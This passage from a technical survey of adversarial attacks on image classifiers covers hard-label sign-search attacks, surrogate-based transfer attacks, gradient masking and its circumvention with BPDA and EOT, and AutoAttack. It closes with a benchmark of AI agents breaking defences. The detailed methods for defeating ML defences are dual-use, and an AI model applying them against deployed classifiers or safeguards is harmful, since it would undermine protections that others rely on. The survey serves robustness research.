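Momentum alone helps in the targeted test but not in the untargeted one, where ARS-OPT does slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Reducing the search space helps more. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from 56 × 56 pixel patterns, which have 9,408 values instead of 268,203. After 10,000 queries in the untargeted test, its change to the image is less than half as large as ARS-OPT's. PARS-OPT, which also uses gradients from two surrogates, performs best of these attacks in the untargeted tests.

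GeoDA, by Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, works well with few queries because it treats the decision boundary as nearly flat. It performs much better than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries, but most of that advantage disappears by 10,000.

### Searching over signs under ℓ∞

Under an ℓ∞ budget, strong perturbations often move every value in the image up or down by the same amount, so the attacker can search over patterns of plus and minus signs. RayS, published in 2020, starts with all plus signs and measures the distance to the boundary in that direction. It then flips the signs in one half of the image and keeps the flip if this brings the boundary nearer. It repeats this with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and so on. RayS resembles the Square Attack but compares distances to the boundary instead of margins.

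RayS uses many queries to measure those distances precisely. ADBA, a later version, flips two neighbouring blocks separately and compares the results. If only one flip gives a wrong label at the current distance, the attacker keeps that one. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance until only one does.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improved the starting pattern. DPAttack splits the original image into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same variation and keeps only the signs of that noise. None of these steps requires a query. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was on average 0.078 away along this pattern, compared with 0.518 along the RayS starting pattern. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs,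 because flipping fixed halves and quarters would cut through the patches in the pattern.

The table shows the untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, for 200 ImageNet images.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
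| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. The HopSkipJump row is hard to reconcile with the original results, where the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017. That median puts at least half the images within 0.05, well above the 21% in the table. The newer test probably used a weaker implementation or weaker settings, so the gap between HopSkipJump and the other attacks is unreliable.

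Liu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services at ε = 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and averaged about 20 queries per success.

### Reaching a chosen class

In a targeted attack, the attacker first has to find a sign pattern that leads to the target class at some distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the signs of the difference between the original image and a second image, and checked whether moving along them ever produced the target label. On an ImageNet DenseNet-121, this worked for 10.1% of pairs when the second image belonged to the target class, and for 0.5% when it did not.

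GuidedRay therefore starts with an image of the target class and makes many variants by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. It tests the sign pattern from each variant with a single query. Once a pattern gives the target label, the attack refines it with the RayS search.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump and 38.9% for RayS. On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2%, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none, even with a larger limit of ε = 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. Most of GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet occurred because it never reached the target class. Even 10,000 queries produced a usable starting pattern for only 42% of images. With 30 example images of the target class instead of one, the success rate rose to 77.4%.

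GuidedRay's advantage over RayS nearly disappears in untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success. In an ImageNet test at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images and RayS on 93.4%.

### The price of losing the scores

In theory, an attacker who is already at the boundary loses little by seeing only labels. Xu and colleagues calculated how closely an estimate based only on signs matches the true gradient. With q random directions at right angles to one another and d input values, the expected square of the cosine similarity is

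[1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / d

If the attacker could measure the size of each slope as well as its sign, the average squared cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be q/d, where q is the number of directions tested and d is the number of input dimensions. For large q, an attacker who sees only signs needs about π/2 times as many directions (57% more) to get an equally good estimate. With 100 directions on a 224 × 224 colour image, the typical cosine similarity is about 0.021 from signs and 0.026 from full slopes.

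In practice the attacker needs more queries, because it also has to find the boundary and return to it after each move. The table compares untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, all of which succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Access | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | 73 | 11 |
| RayS (2020) | Labels | 522 | 263 |
| ADBA | Labels | 249 | 102 |
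| DPAttack (2026) | Labels | 180 | 39 |

RayS and the Square Attack date from about the same time, and RayS needed seven times as many queries on average as the Square Attack. DPAttack needed about 2.5 times as many. These ratios are rough estimates because the Square Attack figures come from a separate experiment with different images.

Hiding the scores seems to hinder targeted attacks, which need a chosen wrong answer, much more than untargeted ones, which accept any wrong answer. In the targeted test on Inception v3 described earlier, the Square Attack, which uses scores, never failed and averaged 4,584 queries. With only labels, GuidedRay succeeded 40.2% of the time on ImageNet, using up to 5,000 queries and a perturbation budget four times as large. The networks differ, so these results don't show exactly how much hiding the scores hinders a targeted attack.

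## Can gradients from a different model replace access to the target?

Gradients from a different model can often replace access to the target if the attacker will accept any wrong answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs FGSM or an iterative attack on a surrogate model and submits the result to the target without querying it first. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred such attacks. The best one used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and fooled seven other undefended image classifiers on 91% to 99% of images. Making the target give one particular wrong answer is much harder.

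### Why another model's gradients help at all

Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another, but that the networks' decision boundaries were much more alike. On a plane through one photograph, every network gave the correct label only in a small central area, and the outlines of these areas nearly coincided. If an attacker moves the image well outside one network's area, the other networks will therefore usually misclassify it too.

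Nearly perpendicular gradients do not necessarily prevent an attack from succeeding. NES succeeds with gradient estimates whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.01, although, unlike a transfer attack, it can adjust its direction with new queries.

### Getting a surrogate

The easiest surrogate to get is a public model trained on the same data as the target. In most of the experiments below, the surrogates and targets were all trained on ImageNet.

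An attacker who has no such model can train one on the target's answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with labels alone:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Ask the target to label each new input, and train the surrogate on all the labels so far.
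4. For each input x, compute the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave. Add the new input x + λ · sign(gradient), where λ is a fixed step size.
5. Return to the third step with the enlarged set.

The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues chose inputs with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

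The main target in "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind trained and hosted. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 labelled images. A surrogate trained on these images classified only 67.0% of MNIST test digits correctly, but its FGSM examples fooled the target 78.7% of the time. A surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST digits reached 81.2% accuracy, and 84.2% of its examples fooled the target. Both attacks used ε = 0.3, a very large budget that lets each pixel change by about 76 brightness levels.

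The attacker needs to query the target only while training the surrogate, and can then attack any number of inputs. Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test images, so the 6,400 queries used for labels came to less than one per image. Because doubling the training set every round quickly increases the number of queries, they suggest extending only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds. If an attacker starts with 100 inputs, doubles the set three times and then adds 400 inputs in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

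The surrogate doesn't have to match the target's architecture, although it helps. In a local test at ε = 0.4, examples from a surrogate with the same architecture fooled the target 75.7% of the time. Examples from surrogates with eight other architectures fooled it between 43.5% and 66.0% of the time, and the rate dropped most when the surrogate had no convolutional layers.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier, using simple logistic regression models as surrogates. With such surrogates, Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.2% and 88.9% of attempts, respectively. Ilyas and colleagues point out, however, that the demonstrations on commercial services used small data sets such as MNIST. Dong, Liao and colleagues considered the number of queries impractical for ImageNet.

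### Why single-step attacks seemed to transfer best

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16 levels. The middle column below covers only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards.

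| Attack on the surrogate | Surrogate's error rate | Successful examples that also fooled the target | Target's error rate on all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The attack that always fooled the surrogate was the worst at fooling the target. The target misclassifies about 22% of images without any attack, and this attack raised that error rate by only about 10 points.

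FGSM works better than BIM when the attacker can choose which images to submit. Such an attacker will discard images that fail to fool the surrogate, and 56% of the remaining FGSM images also fool the target, compared with 46% of BIM's. If the attacker has to alter every image, the two attacks are practically equal, because BIM's higher success rate on the surrogate makes up for its lower transfer rate. FGSM's lead was clearest among examples that pushed the correct class out of the surrogate's top five guesses, where 50% of FGSM's did the same to the target, compared with 15% of BIM's.

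Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice when the attacker has no access to the target. They suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit, meaning that their many steps adapt the image to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Later experiments gave this idea some support. When Dong, Liao and colleagues increased the number of BIM steps from one to ten, the attack's success against other networks gradually fell. Liu and colleagues found that, for their photograph, the area VGG-16 classified correctly contained a small region where VGG-16 was wrong and the other four networks were right. An iterative attack that ends in such a region fools the surrogate but not the other networks.

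Part of the explanation may be that BIM makes smaller changes. FGSM moves every value by the full 16 levels, while BIM often moves values back and forth. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a value that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels from where it started. Larger changes transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising the budget from 8 levels to 16 increased the number of successes on the surrogate by less than 1%, but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%. None of these experiments separates the effect of overfitting from that of the smaller change.

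### Momentum, varied inputs and several surrogates

Dong, Liao and colleagues kept the many steps but made their direction steadier. Their momentum attack adds each new gradient to a running total and follows the signs of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (input gradient at xₜ) / (sum of the absolute values of its entries)

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The division stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight. Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one input value are 3, 2 and −1 in three successive steps. BIM reverses direction at the third step, but the running total is still 4, so the momentum attack continues in the same direction.

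*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) varies the image instead. Before computing each gradient, the attack has a 50% chance of enlarging the image by a random amount, up to about 10%, and padding it with zeros at random positions. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image. Random cropping and resizing during training stop a network from memorising its training images in a similar way.

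They used Inception v3 as the surrogate, with a budget of 15 levels and 5,000 images that all the networks had classified correctly.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| BIM with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% |
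| BIM with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% |

Either change makes BIM transfer at least about as well as FGSM. Together they more than double FGSM's success rates, but they succeeded on only 7% to 14% of images against three adversarially trained networks. In Dong, Liao and colleagues' own test, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, momentum raised BIM's success against Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.

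An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, on the theory that an image that fools many networks will probably fool another. Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, but Dong, Liao and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked better. They attacked three networks together and tested the result on a fourth.

| Target left out of the ensemble | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum |
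|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Plain BIM beats FGSM on every target in this test, which uses several surrogates at once. With one surrogate at a time, FGSM did better in 10 of the 12 pairings of these networks. Both tests used the same budget and number of steps, so taking many steps does not in itself prevent transfer. The overfitting explanation predicts this result, and Dong, Liao and colleagues compare using more surrogates to training a model on more data.

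*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which a momentum attack on an ensemble won both attack tracks. Xie and colleagues improved the method by adding input diversity. When they attacked six networks and tested the results on Inception v3, which they had left out, input diversity raised the momentum attack's success rate from 71.4% to 80.7%.

### Benchmarks under equal conditions

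Wang and colleagues reran the attacks with the same 1,000 images, a budget of 16 levels and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The table shows some of their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which differ more from the surrogate than the two convolutional targets do.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
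| BIM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The old finding about FGSM and BIM holds up but no longer matters much to an attacker, because many newer iterative attacks transfer far better than both. MEF looks for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high at nearby points, so the image can still be adversarial if the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. Momentum alone gains much less over FGSM here than in the original experiments.

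Attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at each step, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. They also found that several newer methods transferred less well than an older one, and they attribute this to papers that chose weak attacks for comparison. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of more than 30 methods, also warns that some earlier conclusions may not hold in practice.

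The choice of stopping point can also distort a ranking of attacks. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020), the momentum attack transfers best partway through its run, so measuring only the last step understates how well it can transfer.

The choice of target models can affect how well attacks appear to transfer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) argues that testing only on convolutional networks overestimates transfer, and proposes testing on 18 varied models. PGD transferred worst in most of the paper's comparisons. Vision transformers were harder to fool with examples made on other models, but were good surrogates.

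Wang and colleagues survey attacks on vision-language models, which process images and text together, but do not rerun the attacks. They attribute transfer between these models to training that places matching images and texts close together in a shared numerical space. Some attacks exploit this by altering the image and the text jointly. Success rates from the image-classifier benchmark are weak evidence about vision-language models because their inputs and training differ from those of image classifiers.

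### Why a chosen wrong answer rarely transfers

Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks between their five networks. With a single surrogate, the target gave the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of images, even though the typical change was about 23 levels per colour value. The other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of untargeted examples with changes of similar size.

An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct class's region, which has a similar boundary in every network, whereas a targeted attack has to move it into the region of one particular class out of 1,000. The networks assigned different wrong labels to images far from the original photograph, so a change that produced the chosen class in the surrogate often produced some other class in the target.

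Ensembles also help with targeted attacks. With four surrogates and a change of about 30 levels, between 11% and 46% of examples produced the chosen label on the fifth network. In one such case that Liu and colleagues mapped, the fifth network's area for the chosen class was in about the same place as in the four surrogates, but much smaller.

Liu and colleagues then submitted their targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and labels they did not know. Of the 100 examples made with four surrogates, 76% got labels unrelated to the true one, but only 18% got labels close to the chosen one. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. They judged by eye whether labels matched, so the percentages are approximate.

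Newer methods have narrowed the gap. L2T, an attack that learns a new combination of image transformations at each step, produced the chosen label on 79.4% of images for Inception v3 and 41.5% for ViT in Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which allowed 300 steps. OPS, the best untargeted attack in the table above, did so on only 27.3% and 13.0%.

### Starting with a surrogate and finishing with queries

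An attacker who can send some queries doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) tested three ways to combine transfer with query-based attacks and found one generally useful. In that method, the attacker first submits a transfer example, which takes one query. If it fails, the attacker starts a query-based attack from it, since it is often closer to success than the original image.

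Suppose 60% of transfer examples succeed and a query-based attack needs 1,000 queries per image. Trying transfer first reduces the average to 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401 queries, before counting any benefit from the better starting point. The real reduction could be smaller, because images that resist transfer may also be harder to attack with queries.

The surrogate can also guide queries to the target. *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (2022) describes P-RGF, which uses the surrogate's gradient to choose better directions for estimating the target's gradient, and so reaches the same success rate with fewer queries. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) also keeps training the surrogate on the target's outputs during the attack.

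*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses queries only to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. The attacker makes an adversarial example from a weighted ensemble, submits it to the target, and adjusts the weights if it fails. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches over ten weights instead of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

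This attack succeeded on more than 99% of images with one or two queries each when any wrong answer counted, and on more than 90% with about three queries each when the attacker chose the class. On Google Cloud Vision, it succeeded in 91% of untargeted attacks, averaging 2.9 queries. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged 73 queries for untargeted attacks and 4,584 for targeted ones in the tests described earlier. The test conditions differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many queries surrogates save, and they leave out the computation spent on the surrogates.

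The label-only attacks on Inception v4 allow a closer comparison, because PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with two surrogates added. The surrogates made the changes almost five times smaller in untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, but hardly helped in targeted attacks with 20,000 queries.

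## Why do some defences stop gradient attacks but not gradient-free ones?

Some defences hide a classifier's gradient without removing its adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. FGSM and PGD then lack a useful gradient to follow, but an attacker can still succeed by changing the input and comparing the resulting scores. A masked classifier therefore looks robust when researchers test it only with gradient attacks. But some gradient-free attacks fail on masked classifiers too, and an attacker who knows the defence can often restore a useful gradient.

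### An adversarial example behind a flat gradient

Suppose a classifier rounds its single input x to the nearest tenth, giving r, and computes the correct class's margin as 11 − 20r. The original input is 0.52, and the budget allows a change of up to 0.05. Since 0.52 rounds to 0.5, the margin is 1 and the classifier is right. An input of 0.56 rounds to 0.6, which gives a margin of −1 and a wrong answer.

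An attacker cannot tell this from the gradient at 0.52. Moving x to 0.521 leaves r at 0.5, so the slope of the margin is exactly zero and FGSM does not change the input. PGD also makes no progress unless its random start lands above 0.55, which happens one time in five. With thousands of input values, a random start succeeds much less often because the random changes mostly cancel out.

The Square Attack changes values by the full budget, so here it tries 0.47 or 0.57, and 0.57 works. NES could still fail, because if it compares the margins at 0.51 and 0.53, both are 1 and the estimated slope is zero. Avoiding the exact gradient helps only if the trial changes are large enough to cross a rounding boundary.

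### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which had been argued to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper sorted the causes into three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000.

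Defences that make random choices each time they classify an input produce stochastic gradients. One ImageNet defence randomly resizes and pads each image, much as some transfer attacks do to diversify their inputs. A gradient computed for one size and padding may be a poor guide to attacking the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation many times before it classifies the input. The backward pass multiplies the effects of all the repetitions. If each of 100 repetitions halves the gradient, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each makes it 1.5 times larger, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses an image-generating model to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it.

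Masking can also arise by accident during training, as it sometimes does when a network trains on single-step attacks.

### Random search on masked networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the Square Attack with ℓ2 changes on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Gradient masking makes PGD ineffective on this network under ℓ2 changes. Each query-based attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

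| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 restart | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduces robust accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduces it to 2.4%.

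Avoiding gradients does not explain this success, since SignHunter also works from queries and leaves accuracy at 94.9%. SignHunter tries only patterns that change every pixel by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 limits the change to each pixel to 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so it easily resists changes this small. The ℓ2 version of the Square Attack concentrates its changes in small areas, where they can be much larger.

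The other two attacks have different weaknesses. SimBA makes small changes that it cannot undo. Bandits estimates gradients, and at 2.5 it does only slightly better than PGD with 100 restarts.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits during training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a single run of PGD left accuracy at 70.6%, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%. The other gradient-free attacks were again much weaker, with Bandits leaving accuracy at 37.3% and SignHunter at 65.7%.

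PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced the same network's accuracy to 5.0%. The network's gradients are therefore misleading from most starting points but not all, and the Square Attack's main advantage is that it needs far less computation. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence, at ε = 16/255, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 7.2% for the Square Attack.

### Repairing the gradient

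An attacker with white-box access can adapt a gradient attack to the defence. Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier unchanged on the forward pass, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a similar smooth function on the backward pass.

Rounding changes an input only a little, so the attacker can pretend that it returns the input unchanged and has a slope of 1. In the example above, the margin falls by 20 for each unit increase in r, so the attacker assumes the same slope for x and raises it. With steps of 0.01, the input reaches 0.56 after four steps. More generally, if a defence applies a preprocessing step g before a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker uses

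gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

The smooth function should replace the blocked step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth replacement on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Even when used correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

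To attack a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.2 on average, but the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, but averaging 100 draws reduces this to about 2%.

If a defence repeats a computation many times, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the computation would leave unchanged, and so avoid computing gradients through it. BPDA can also work, by computing gradients as if the whole computation returned its input. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend this way.

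| Defence | Test set | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The adapted attacks fully circumvented six of the seven masked defences and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search for a similar image is imperfect, so it alters these examples, which often makes the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

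Gradient masking can weaken a defence that works. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. An attack adapted to the defence reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves on its own. According to Athalye and colleagues, the network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

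### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without white-box access succeeds more often than a white-box gradient attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
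- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

In each case, a gradient attack has failed to find adversarial examples that it should have been able to find. A white-box attacker could always run the query-based attack instead, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation could replace the image with one from another class. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed this kind of failure, since adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

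These signs can also have other causes. For example, a badly chosen step size can make PGD do worse than FGSM. The fifth sign applies to iterative attacks, because FGSM's success rate levels off at larger budgets even on undefended networks.

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is free of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. Focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network, they argue that the list does not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might be incomplete.

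### Why AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth is the Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

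Auto-PGD has two versions because a network can mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss merely by producing large logits. Suppose an input's logits are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first. Multiplying all the network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change the label it gives any input, so the same adversarial examples still work. But the correct class's probability for this input now rounds to 1, and the computed gradient rounds to zero.

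The second version of Auto-PGD therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, the DLR is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the ratio is (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4 both before and after the multiplication. The attacker tries to push it below zero.

The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. Each row is named after the defence paper's first author. Mądry's network uses adversarial training.

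| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

The gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy on Xiao's network more than any gradient attack does, and one of the gradient attacks, FAB, fails on every image. On Chan's network, the Square Attack leaves 71.4% accuracy, while Auto-PGD, a gradient attack, leaves almost none. A researcher who ran only one kind of attack would badly overestimate the robustness of one of these defences.

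Mądry's network shows no such split. The three gradient attacks give similar results, and the Square Attack is about nine points weaker, as expected when the exact gradient is a good guide to finding adversarial examples. AutoAttack still slightly outperforms its best component attack because the attacks succeed on somewhat different images.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for all but one of 49 deterministic networks, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The Square Attack was the best of AutoAttack's components, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

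Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack. It uses the same settings for every network, so it cannot provide the tailored replacement that BPDA needs for a step that blocks gradients.

### Disputes over adaptive, randomised and purification defences

After 2018, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how a defence works. Many of these tests were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the papers proposing them had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and cannot be automated.

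Randomised defences are especially easy to misjudge because randomness can hinder query-based attacks more than gradient-based ones. When the Square Attack compares two scores, the difference may come from the defence's noise rather than the change to the image. Croce and Hein tested one randomised CIFAR-10 defence with 82.4% accuracy on clean images. Auto-PGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step, reduced its accuracy to 48.8%. The Square Attack, averaging 20 queries for each trial change, reduced it only to 78.6%. The Square Attack was limited to 1,000 trials, so more queries might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a researcher who checked whether the query-based attack beat the gradient-based one would have seen no warning sign in these results.

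A defence that uses randomness can offer a guarantee if it comes with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common label, and proves that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that label. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that changes can typically exceed this size and still be invisible to people, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

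Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. PixelDefend was an early example, and newer ones add noise to the image and use a diffusion model to remove it. Such a defence can be random and also require differentiating through a very long computation, so it may mask gradients in two ways at once. According to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), attacks designed with knowledge of the defence have reduced the robustness of diffusion purification below the levels originally reported.

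The same paper tested simpler transformations on images of web-shop pages given to an AI agent. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% and added noise kept it at 39.6%. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two noise draws per step, reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The methods from 2018 therefore still remove most of the protection that these transformations seem to give.

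### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Adapting an attack means reading someone else's code, finding the step that blocks the gradient and working around it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether AI agents could do this on their own. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code or third-party versions, and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and counts as breaking a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack.

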